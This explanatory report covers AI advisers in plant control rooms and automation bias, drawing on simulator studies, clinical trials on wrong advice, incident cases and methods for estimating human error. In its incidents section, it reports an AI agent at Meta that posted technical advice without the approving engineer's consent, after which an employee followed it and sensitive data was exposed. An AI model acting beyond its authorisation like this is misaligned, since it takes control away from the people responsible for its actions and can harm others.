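Researchers usually measure workload with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental and physical demands, time pressure, effort and frustration, and their own performance. Situation awareness is harder to measure. With the SART method, people rate their own awareness after the task. With SPAM, a researcher asks them about the plant while they work. With SAGAT, the researcher freezes the simulator, hides the displays and asks about the state of the plant.

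Self-ratings are the weakest of these measures, because an operator who missed an alarm doesn't know about it and may still give a high rating. Asking operators questions during the task avoids that problem, but their answers depend on when the researcher asks.

### A simulated formaldehyde plant

Researchers in Turin and Dublin used a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, describe four groups of 23, each with more support than the one before:

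| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not prioritised | On paper | No |
| 2 | Prioritised | On paper | No |
| 3 | Prioritised | On screen | No |
| 4 | Prioritised | On screen | Yes |

Every participant faced three faults. In the first, the automatic control of nitrogen flow into a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the flow by hand before the pressure fell too far. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed. The backup started slowly, so the participant also had to turn down the pump emptying the tank. The third fault, in the cooling system, set off an alarm flood. Only a field operator could repair the system, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute.

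Group 4's recommender was not a language model. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, describe how they built the plant's physics and the cost of possible accidents into a network of probabilities. For each action *a*, the program considers every possible state of the plant *h*, and weights the value of the outcome by how probable that state is given the readings *e*:

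EU(*a*) = Σ U(*a*, *h*) × P(*h* | *e*)

The program looks up to ten minutes ahead and recommends the action with the highest total. For the first fault, it recommended a manual nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, which had learned by trial and error, narrowed this to 5.6. If the second program had chosen a number outside the range, the participant would have seen only the range. The advice was a short list of steps with numbers, which takes less time to read than a paragraph from a language model.

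Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared people who had the recommender with people who had only the on-screen procedures. The table shows the average time from the fault to the first corrective action. The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one measured if the recommender had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Fault | Without recommender | With recommender | *p*-value |
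|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen control | 276 seconds | 107 seconds | Below 0.01 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 seconds | 63 seconds | Below 0.01 |
| Cooling, with alarm flood | 190 seconds | 117 seconds | 0.14 |

For the first two faults, people with the recommender acted about three minutes sooner, recovered the plant faster and had fewer alarms. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference Amazu and colleagues found was that people with the recommender acknowledged more alarms.

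On one measure from the flood, the group without the recommender may even have done better. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report an average "response time" of 788 seconds without it and 680 seconds with it. They treat shorter times as better, but Amazu and colleagues define this measure, for the third fault, as how long the participant kept the reactor under control, so longer is better. If both papers used the same definition, the recommender's users lost control sooner on average, although the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

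Acting sooner did not lead to fewer failures. Amazu and colleagues counted an error if the tank pressure was not recovering by the end, or if the reactor reached its highest temperature alarm. The recommender did not significantly change the error rate for any fault. Only alarm prioritisation did, reducing errors in the flood (*p* = 0.034). Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between groups 1 and 2, so one or two would probably fall below 0.05 by chance. However, group 2 also kept the reactor under control for longer (*p* = 0.002), which makes the benefit more believable. On this evidence, a plant with too many alarms should prioritise them before it buys an AI adviser.

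An earlier trial, summarised by Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, did find fewer errors. In it, 32 graduate students had to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event at a nuclear plant. They made 25% fewer errors and decided 25% faster with help from a rule-based program. This task is narrower than bringing a plant back under control, and is similar to the document search that utilities already use language models for.

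### Did the students lose track of the plant?

In Mietkiewicz and colleagues' study, frustration was the only one of the six NASA-TLX workload ratings that fell significantly with the recommender, and the overall score did not fall significantly. The group with the recommender also had a lower average heart rate, but the difference was only borderline significant. The paper concludes that the recommender noticeably reduced workload, but these results show a smaller effect.

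Mietkiewicz and colleagues also report a loss of situation awareness among people with the recommender. The two groups rated their own awareness about the same on SART, but the group with the recommender scored lower on the SPAM questions about monitoring and intervention. The researchers suggest that this group relied too much on the recommender, while people who worked through the procedures took longer but understood the situation better. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation, since people with the recommender looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures.

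But the researchers questioned the groups at different moments. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Experiment data* that most participants got the questions at set times, such as the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes. People with the recommender got them immediately after specific actions, when they may have been busy checking the result. The timing could explain some or all of the lower scores.

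Abbas and colleagues also report that, among people who had the recommender, those who followed it more closely tended to score higher on SPAM, which doesn't fit the over-reliance explanation well. Perhaps attentive people did better at both. Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract that awareness increased, but their results show lower scores. The loss of awareness is plausible, but this experiment doesn't establish it. All these papers draw on the same experiment, so they don't confirm one another.

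### A language model adviser under pressure

Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) tested a language model in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*. Ten employees of the simulation company CAE, none with military experience, guarded a simulated industrial site using a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. When a threat appeared, they had to send a unit to identify it and then the right units to resolve it. Alarm handling is similar because several unexplained problems may compete for the operator's attention.

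Each person completed four ten-minute sessions, with and without the adviser at two levels of demand. Low-demand sessions had five threats, one after another, while high-demand sessions had 14, which could overlap.

The adviser combined three OpenAI models. The o1 model wrote an overall plan at the start. Whenever the situation changed, the faster o1-mini suggested the next step within about ten seconds. GPT-4o answered the participants' questions.

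| Average result | Low demand, no adviser | Low demand, adviser | High demand, no adviser | High demand, adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80.0% | 76.0% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Time to investigate a threat | 40.7 s | 47.5 s | 73.3 s | 73.1 s |
| Further time to resolve it | 69.1 s | 89.6 s | 64.1 s | 50.6 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 38.6 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |

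At high demand, people investigated about 11.7 of the 14 threats without the adviser and 9.4 with it, a statistically significant drop of 16.5 percentage points (*p* = 0.006, after a correction for multiple comparisons). Dividing the drop by the published test statistic (*t* = 4.44) gives a standard error of about 3.7 points, which for ten people means a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 25 points. The adviser had no significant effect on the other measures in the table.

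People resolved about six threats at high demand either way, so the threats they skipped may have been ones they would have left unresolved. Skipping them would still matter in a control room, because an operator can choose to postpone a known problem but can't judge the urgency of an alarm that nobody has looked into.

Eye tracking suggests that people investigated fewer threats because the adviser distracted them. At high demand, they spent an average of 92 seconds looking at it, and their time looking at the simulation fell from 386 to 312 seconds. They asked it less than one detailed question per session, so most of the distraction seems to have come from reading its suggestions.

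Price and colleagues read the logs and found most of the advice credible, though they did not score its accuracy. The adviser also made up details, including a main entrance on the north side of the site, where there was water, and, in one participant's session, extra armed units when only one was available. Participants' average trust rating was 70.0 at low demand and 52.5 at high demand.

### How far the result applies

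The study had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a ten-point change in the share of threats resolved. Some of its statistics are also inconsistent. For example, Price and colleagues report an *F* value of 0.37 with a *p*-value of 0.001, which is impossible for the numbers of observations they give. The paired comparisons, including the one for investigated threats, do not have this problem.

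The adviser also had little chance to help. Much the same strategy worked for every threat, and the adviser had no data on where the units were, so it couldn't recommend the nearest one. The participants were learning the simulator and the adviser at the same time. The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably answer faster and make up less information. Operators would still need time to read a paragraph of advice, so designers would also need to shorten it or put it on the display operators already watch.

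*LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) reports a similar loss of attention in a more recent experiment, a simulated rescue. People with a language model rescued more victims per step, but not significantly more in total, and they spent less time looking at the game area. This drop in viewing time was smaller among people with more expertise, so licensed operators might cope with an adviser better than novices do.

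Developers often report faster work rather than better performance. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, says its assistant for particle accelerator staff cuts some tasks from hours to minutes. This helps an engineer who has to find a few signals among more than 230,000, but it doesn't show how well staff handle a fault. Stanford University (2026) describes an iPad assistant for pilots, which researchers tried in a simulator and in a Learjet. The assistant can search checklists and return guidance within seconds, but a pilot still has to read the guidance and fly the aircraft.

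Some claims about workload have even less evidence to support them. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* claims that a natural language interface "reduces cognitive load", but the published test checked GPT-4o's answers and did not measure workload.

### Why there are no trials with licensed operators

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and Old Dominion University have started with students and laboratory employees rather than operators. In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) wrote that nobody had yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear plants affect trust in language models. They were testing whether colour-coding a model's answers changes people's behaviour, trust and eye movements, and were comparing the students with the employees. Korean researchers have tested language model agents in reactor simulators,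 but they measured the agents' performance, not that of operators using them.

Power grids have no such trial either. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in grid control rooms as "still in its infancy". GridOptions, one of the first such tools in a control room, offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines.

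Licensed crews are also hard to get. The Nuclear Energy Agency's page on the *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project* reports that one crew took part in studies at Halden's simulator laboratory in 2022, and seven in 2023. But larger studies are possible. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment with 33 licensed operators, who handled a simulated leak from a reactor's cooling circuit into its steam system. The researchers tracked the operators' eye movements and measured their situation awareness with SAGAT and SART. They were building a model to predict situation awareness, but a similar experiment could compare operators with and without an assistant.

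### What a decisive trial would measure

Studies should mainly measure what happens to the plant. If researchers simulated the Columbia trip, they could record the lowest water level, how long the level took to stabilize and any required steps the crew missed. Reaction time alone would be misleading, since the students in Turin and Dublin acted sooner with the recommender but did not make significantly fewer errors.

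Workload and awareness should come second, and researchers should ask every crew the awareness questions at the same points in the scenario. They could also switch the assistant off halfway through to see whether the crew still knows what the plant is doing. Some scenarios should include wrong advice. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information*, an Idaho National Laboratory paper, covers how to measure both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust. Researchers would need to measure both, because a crew that rejected everything would never follow wrong advice but would gain nothing from the assistant.

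A fair trial would also compare the assistant with a good alternative, such as prioritised alarms and searchable procedures. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) describes such a study, in which the same people made factory decisions with a chatbot and a dashboard, in varying order. Crews would need time to practise with the assistant first, so that the trial didn't mainly measure how people cope with unfamiliar software.

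IFE, which runs Halden, already has software that replays a simulator session with its audio, screens, operator actions and plant responses. It also has software for scoring crews consistently. Assessors could score the replays with the assistant's screen hidden to avoid bias.

The number of crews depends heavily on the design. Suppose that crews fail a difficult scenario 20% of the time, and that an assistant would cut this to 10%. If each crew did the scenario once, either with or without the assistant, researchers who wanted an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level would need this many crews in each group:

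*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.15 × 0.85) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9)]² / 0.1² ≈ 199

At Halden's 2023 rate of seven crews a year, that would take more than fifty years. A more practical design would have each crew do matched scenarios with and without the assistant and use a continuous measure, such as the lowest water level. If the average improvement were half the standard deviation of the differences between each crew's two results, about 34 crews would be enough. Utilities already train their crews on simulators, so several utilities could run such a trial together during normal training.

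In its control room research, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran three baseline experiments, then repeated the work with formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator to see whether the findings still applied. Researchers could test language model assistants in similar stages, using students to find obvious design faults before taking up licensed crews' time.

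## When do operators follow wrong advice?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether licensed operators follow wrong advice from a language model. Researchers have tested this with physicians, who are also licensed and make serious decisions. Wrong advice lowered the physicians' accuracy even when they had taken a course on AI, and it was most persuasive when a citation seemed to support it.

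### Commission and omission errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Suppose the feed pumps run erratically after a trip, as they did at Columbia. The operator could make a commission error by following an assistant's wrong recommendation to shut the pumps off, or an omission error by not checking the pumps because the assistant's summary left them out.

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied these errors in the 1990s, partly with pilots in cockpit simulators. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) summarises their work. Pilots had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but in the simulator they did. They also followed recommendations that contradicted their own earlier assessments and other evidence. What operators say they would do is therefore a poor guide to whether they will follow a wrong recommendation.

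In later experiments, people who felt personally accountable for their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Teams did no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag. This is a concern for control rooms, which rely on crew members to catch each other's mistakes.

The best-known explanation comes from a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises it, complacency is the tendency to rely on an aid, and bias is the tendency to adopt its advice without checking. Both result from how people divide their attention. An operator can't study every display at once, so it makes sense to spend less time on the ones an aid has monitored reliably for months, and this habit grows stronger the longer nothing goes wrong. Stein points out that an aid that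 is 95% accurate may cause its worst failures after people have learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

### Trials with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the clearest test with a language model, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

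| Average result | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

If the whole drop came from the three cases with wrong advice, physicians' reasoning scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Some of the drop may reflect the loss of good advice. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether the wrong advice left physicians worse off than no advice would have.

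Experience offers some protection against following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that radiology residents with more training were much less susceptible, but it tested only 20 residents, too few to establish the size of the difference.

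Other studies report much lower rates, partly because they calculate them over all cases, including those where the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI advice. They switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of these, or about 7%. Stein cites 6 to 11% for older clinical studies.

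*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians on 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer with citations from a retrieval-augmented model and could revise theirs. The wrong answers were the model's own mistakes, not planted ones. Physicians gave up a correct answer after seeing a wrong one in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2%. But this could only happen in the 48 decisions where the physician was right and the model was wrong, and it happened in 35% of those.

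### How often must an assistant be right?

An assistant that sometimes misleads people can still help overall. Take an invented example in which operators make the wrong decision 10% of the time alone, 2% of the time with right advice and 60% of the time with wrong advice. If the assistant is right with probability *p*, their error rate with it is:

0.02*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*)

The assistant helps only if this is below 0.10, which means:

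*p* > (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.02) ≈ 0.86

An assistant that was right 80% of the time would raise these operators' error rate from 10% to 13.6%. An assistant must be very accurate to help them because they already make few errors. Every 100 pieces of right advice prevent 8 errors, while every 100 pieces of wrong advice add 50, so one wrong answer cancels out about six right ones.

An assistant can clear this bar on routine events and miss it on rare ones. Suppose that one event in 20 is rare, and that the assistant is right about 95% of routine events but only 70% of rare ones:

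| Events | Errors without the assistant | Errors with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 10% | 4.9% |
| Rare | 10% | 19.4% |
| All | 10% | 5.6% |

A company that looked only at the average would see errors fall by almost half, while errors in rare events nearly doubled.

The example assumes that operators working alone do as well on rare events as on routine ones, which is often untrue. If they made the wrong decision 30% of the time on rare events, the threshold for the assistant to help would fall to about 52%, and the same assistant would meet it. The danger is probably greatest in rare events that crews handle well because they practise them on a simulator, but that the model has little information about.

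The same calculation works with the counts from Chanda and colleagues. Their model's right answers cut the physicians' error rate from 27% to 10%, and its wrong answers raised it from 48% to 66%. With effects of that size, the model had to be right more than about 53% of the time to reduce errors overall, and it was right in 87.5% of the decisions. The physicians had much more to gain than the invented operators because they answered 29% of the questions wrongly on their own.

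Working alone, the physicians also made many more errors on the questions that the model got wrong (48%, against 27% on the others). Some questions seem to be hard for both people and models, so an operator may be least able to judge the assistant's advice when it is wrong.

### What makes wrong advice convincing?

Fluent text may strengthen automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. A direct test could give people the same wrong advice as a bare instruction and as a well-written paragraph. UC Irvine (2025) reports experiments with 301 people that found a mismatch between how reliable people think a model's answers are and how reliable they are.

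Advice may also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports an experiment in which access to AI advice cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%. In a control room, "I don't know" can be a good answer, because a crew with symptom-based procedures can act without a diagnosis.

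Citations should help people catch mistakes, but they can also make a wrong answer look well supported. When physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians already leaning towards the model's answer may have judged its citations more generously. A similar problem could arise in a plant if an assistant cited a genuine page on feed pumps to support an instruction that applies only to a different type of pump.

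Physicians were also more likely to follow right advice when a citation seemed to support it. Those who had been wrong switched to the model's right answer 77% of the time with such a citation and 34% of the time without one.

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), an assistant's explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone, but otherwise they can increase it. If an assistant attributes a falling water level to a closed valve, the operator can look at the valve. If it infers a leak from a pattern of 40 alarms, checking the argument could take as long as diagnosing the problem independently, and a busy operator may accept it because it sounds reasonable.

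*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 cases, with either no help or GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. The table shows how often the radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis. Where it gives two figures, the first is for cases with a correct explanation and the second for cases with an incorrect one.

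| Format of the advice | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 25% and 31% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short reason | 63% and 80% (first diagnosis on the list) |

Physicians who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as the group that saw little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues still conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find the model's mistakes. The group that saw it was the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above the group without help, but GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

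The ranked-list result may matter more in control rooms, since a list of possible causes is an obvious format for an alarm assistant. These radiologists followed a wrong first entry most of the time, even though a list might be expected to encourage people to consider alternatives.

Other studies also suggest that explanations offer limited protection. A large US study that Stein cites tested a deliberately biased AI that was not a language model. The AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, but the difference was not significant. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased answers greatly reduced the benefit of a model's advice, and that step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

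### Ignoring good advice

Operators can also trust an assistant too little. Human factors researchers call this disuse, and false alarms are a common cause.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at 16 clinics in Kenya. A language model read clinicians' notes during consultations and raised a red alert if something looked incorrect or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged about 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts considered the clinicians' response justified in 28.4% of cases.

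Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without it, which was not a significant difference. The low use of its advice may be one reason, but failures were also so rare that the trial could have missed a small benefit.

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave more wrong answers because they ignored good advice than because they followed bad advice. Physicians who had been wrong failed to adopt the model's right answer in 61 of 171 cases, while physicians changed only 17 correct answers to wrong ones. Making these physicians more suspicious of everything the model wrote could easily have lowered their accuracy.

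Whether operators follow wrong advice depends on whether they can tell it from good advice. In an experiment described in STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), 19 surgeons had trouble telling the two apart. They accepted 76.9% of the correct suggestions an AI (not a language model) made about where to cut, but also 60.6% of the incorrect ones.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* found that cardiologists caught most of a language model's hallucinations and made fewer errors overall with its help. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the model's responses. One hallucination was a heart-scan finding that the patient's data did not mention, which is the kind of mistake that a specialist can check quickly.

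### Remedies

One remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, and Stein recommends it for conclusions that are significant for safety. It isn't enough by itself. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians always answered first and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong. Deciding first would also delay the assistant's help in a control room. A crew could perhaps decide first on a diagnosis while carrying on with the procedure, but not on every alarm.

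Another remedy is to show how confident the model is, for example with the colour-coding that Yamani and colleagues were testing. Stein also wants an assistant's assumptions and known limits to be displayed prominently rather than in footnotes. But Chanda and colleagues warn that people may accept a confidence score, like a citation, instead of checking the answer. A score of 90% is useful only if answers with that score are right about 90% of the time, and developers have few examples of rare events to test that on.

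General warnings seem to do little. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomised trial in which warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong did not meaningfully change medical students' diagnoses. These students already gave its advice little weight, so warnings might have more effect on people who trust it more. The Pakistani physicians were still swayed by wrong advice after a 20-hour course, but their trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

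Training that exposes operators to failures is more promising. Stein reports that in aviation, deliberately making the automation fail during training reduces automation bias more than warnings alone. Instructors could insert wrong advice into nuclear crews' simulator sessions and record how often the crews catch it. Stein recommends repeating similar blind tests over time for people who review safety documents. A falling detection rate would reveal growing complacency before it caused an accident.

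Operators may not learn from ordinary experience that advice is wrong. *Врачи продолжали доверять ошибочным подсказкам искусственного интеллекта вопреки данным о выздоровлении* (Хусаинов, 2026) reports on two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute with 223 physicians in total. An AI system classified fictional patients as more or less likely to benefit from a new drug. The physicians decided whether to prescribe it and then learned whether each patient recovered. Many kept following the classification although the results contradicted it, and in one experiment they failed to notice that the drug didn't work at all. An operator could make the same mistake if they followed wrong advice and the plant then recovered for some other reason.

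### Emergencies and document review

Time pressure may worsen the consequences of bias without making bias more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology experts gave up correct judgements at about the same rate with and without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry.

People who review documents have more protection against wrong advice. Stein notes that a nuclear safety review can take months, passes through several layers of checking and requires written reasons. But a long review also gives bad habits time to form. Reviewers may lose the skills they need to find mistakes, assume that a colleague has already checked the AI's work, or overlook what the AI left out.

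*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) offers a theory of how safety engineers come to follow wrong advice when they start from an AI's draft. According to the theory, the draft shapes what they think of as a hazard, and they become more likely to doubt any hazard it doesn't list. They also spend most of their effort checking what is already in the draft. Siddique puts this share at 60 to 70%, which is an estimate and not a measurement.

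In Siddique's theory, these effects multiply. Suppose an engineer alone would find 80% of the hazards in a system and an AI would find 60%, and that whether one finds a hazard doesn't affect the other's chance of finding it. If they worked separately and combined their lists, they would find 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 92%. Now suppose the engineer reads the AI's draft first, and each of the three effects multiplies the engineer's chance of finding a hazard by 0.8. The engineer would find 0.8 × 0.8³ ≈ 41%, and the two lists together would cover about 76%, less than the 80% the engineer would have found alone.

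These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If each effect left 90% instead of 80%, the combined list would cover about 83%, and the draft would help slightly. Working separately would still be better. Engineers can do that for a safety analysis, but a crew in an emergency rarely has time for two independent diagnoses.

### Documented incidents

There appears to be no public report of an operator in a plant or grid control room acting on wrong advice from language models. This is weak evidence of safety, because few control rooms use them, and an incident report might record only the operator's mistake.

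Trained operators have made fatal errors by following older kinds of automation. In 2003, during the Iraq war, operators of the US Patriot missile system fired on two friendly aircraft that the system had classified as threats, killing three people. Stein cites a later analysis that attributed the errors to unwarranted trust in the classification, and traced that trust to training and organisational culture as well as to the crews.

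The closest case with a language model comes from an online shop. In a statement about several outages in 2026, Amazon confirmed that one involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company said the underlying cause was that its systems had let a user's error spread too far, which it described as unrelated to AI. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document had first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that the reference had been removed before the meeting about them. A control room assistant could fail in the same way if its document store contained an old revision of a procedure.

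An AI agent at Meta posted technical advice on an internal forum without the approval of the engineer using it, according to The Information. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* adds that an employee reportedly followed the advice, which was inaccurate, and that unauthorised employees could see sensitive data for nearly two hours. Meta confirmed the incident but said nobody had mishandled user data.

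A case from farming shows how earlier success can build trust. TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* reports that a farmer in Chuzhou, China, destroyed a field of sesame seedlings by following a chatbot's advice on weeds and pests without checking it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* reports that he had followed its advice successfully for months.

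Wrong advice may also reach industrial workers through documents. In a survey covered by EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026), 20% of workers said they had witnessed an adverse outcome associated with an AI error in a safety document. Their answers don't establish that the error caused the outcome. A worker who follows a wrong written instruction may never know that a language model produced it.

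## How is the risk of human error calculated when an assistant is involved?

Operators sometimes follow wrong advice, and a plant's owner needs to know how much this adds to the risk of an accident. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of risk assessment that deals with such mistakes. An analyst takes an action that safety depends on, such as starting a backup pump by hand, and estimates its human error probability, the chance that the crew does it wrongly or too late. The established methods predate language model assistants, so analysts have to decide where to include an assistant in the calculation.

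### From a mistake to an accident rate

The estimate is one input to a probabilistic risk assessment, which models the chains of events that could damage a reactor. Bye describes the core of the assessment as three questions from the NRC: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

In an invented example, the main feed pumps stop once in ten years, the backup pump fails to start automatically one time in 100, and the operators then fail to start it by hand one time in 100. The rate at which all three happen is:

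0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year

That is once in 100,000 years. An assistant that halved the operators' error probability would halve this rate, and one that made them five times as likely to fail would multiply it by five.

The NRC uses human error probabilities to review licence changes based on risk calculations, to assess events and to judge how serious inspection findings are. A utility could therefore benefit from claiming that an assistant makes its crews more reliable, and the NRC would need a way to check that claim.

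### Three methods

SPAR-H starts from a base error rate of 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action such as pressing a button. The analyst multiplies this rate by factors for conditions such as stress, available time, training and display quality. High stress doubles the rate and barely adequate time multiplies it by ten, so a diagnosis under both conditions would fail 20% of the time (0.01 × 2 × 10).

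The NRC is exploring a move from SPAR-H to a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, for assessing events and degraded equipment, according to Hunter, Pan and colleagues. IDHEAS-ECA divides an action into critical tasks and considers five functions that each task may need: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams. Twenty factors, from noise to mental fatigue, can make a failure of these functions more likely. The analyst combines them into *Pc*, the probability that one of the functions fails. A second number, *Pt*, is the probability that the crew needs more time than it has. The overall error probability is:

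1 − (1 − *Pc*)(1 − *Pt*)

The best-known version of THERP comes from a 1983 handbook. *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) describes it as arguably the first HRA method and notes that analysts still use its numbers. Its dependence formulas estimate how much more likely a second failure becomes after a first. For example, two people who read the same misleading label on a valve provide much less protection than two people who check the valve in different ways.

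### Where does the assistant belong?

The simplest choice is to treat the assistant as one of the conditions that change the operator's error rate. Skogstad and colleagues suggest that it could count as part of the displays, a factor in task complexity, or a matter of training. They also mention the teamwork factor in Petro-HRA, a method for the petroleum industry, which could apply if analysts come to regard an AI system as more like a person than software.

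SPAR-H's display factor already covers software, but its multipliers vary widely. A good display halves the error rate for a diagnosis, from 1% to 0.5%, while a misleading one multiplies it by 50, to 50%. An assistant could be good in most events and misleading in one, and a single multiplier can't describe both. Skogstad and colleagues acknowledge that nobody set the existing values with AI in mind, and would prefer new factors and task types.

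IDHEAS-ECA lets analysts give an assistant less credit, because its factors can only raise the error probability or leave it unchanged. An analyst can lower the estimate only if the assistant removes a specific problem, such as missing information, or saves time.

The time term can matter a lot. Suppose a crew has ten minutes for an action and needs seven on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes and a normal distribution. If *Pc* is 1%, one minute more or less has the following effect:

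| Effect of the assistant | Average time needed | *Pt* | Overall error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 7 minutes | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Saves a minute | 6 minutes | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Costs a minute | 8 minutes | 9.1% | 10.0% |

Either effect is plausible. The students at the simulated formaldehyde plant acted sooner with a recommender. The busy novices guarding a simulated site spent a minute and a half of each session looking at a language model's advice.

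Another choice is to add new failure modes to the analysis. *IDHEAS-ECA*, a wiki page about the method of the same name, proposes four. Operators may follow wrong advice without evaluating it, ignore a genuine alert after too many useless ones, misunderstand what the assistant knows, or fail to resolve a disagreement with it. The page assigns the last of these to a "teamwork" function, which it argues makes the method well suited to assistants. But the method has no such function. Its fifth function covers coordination between separate teams, and an assistant that advises one crew would affect the other four functions.

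Bye doubts that AI adds failure modes beyond those of ordinary automation, because the human's role is what matters and most modern HRA methods start from the human. This seems right for the operator's side, since failing to check a valve number is a familiar mistake, even if a number invented by the assistant is a new kind of wrong information. But the risk model also needs a probability that the assistant is wrong, and none of these methods supplies one.

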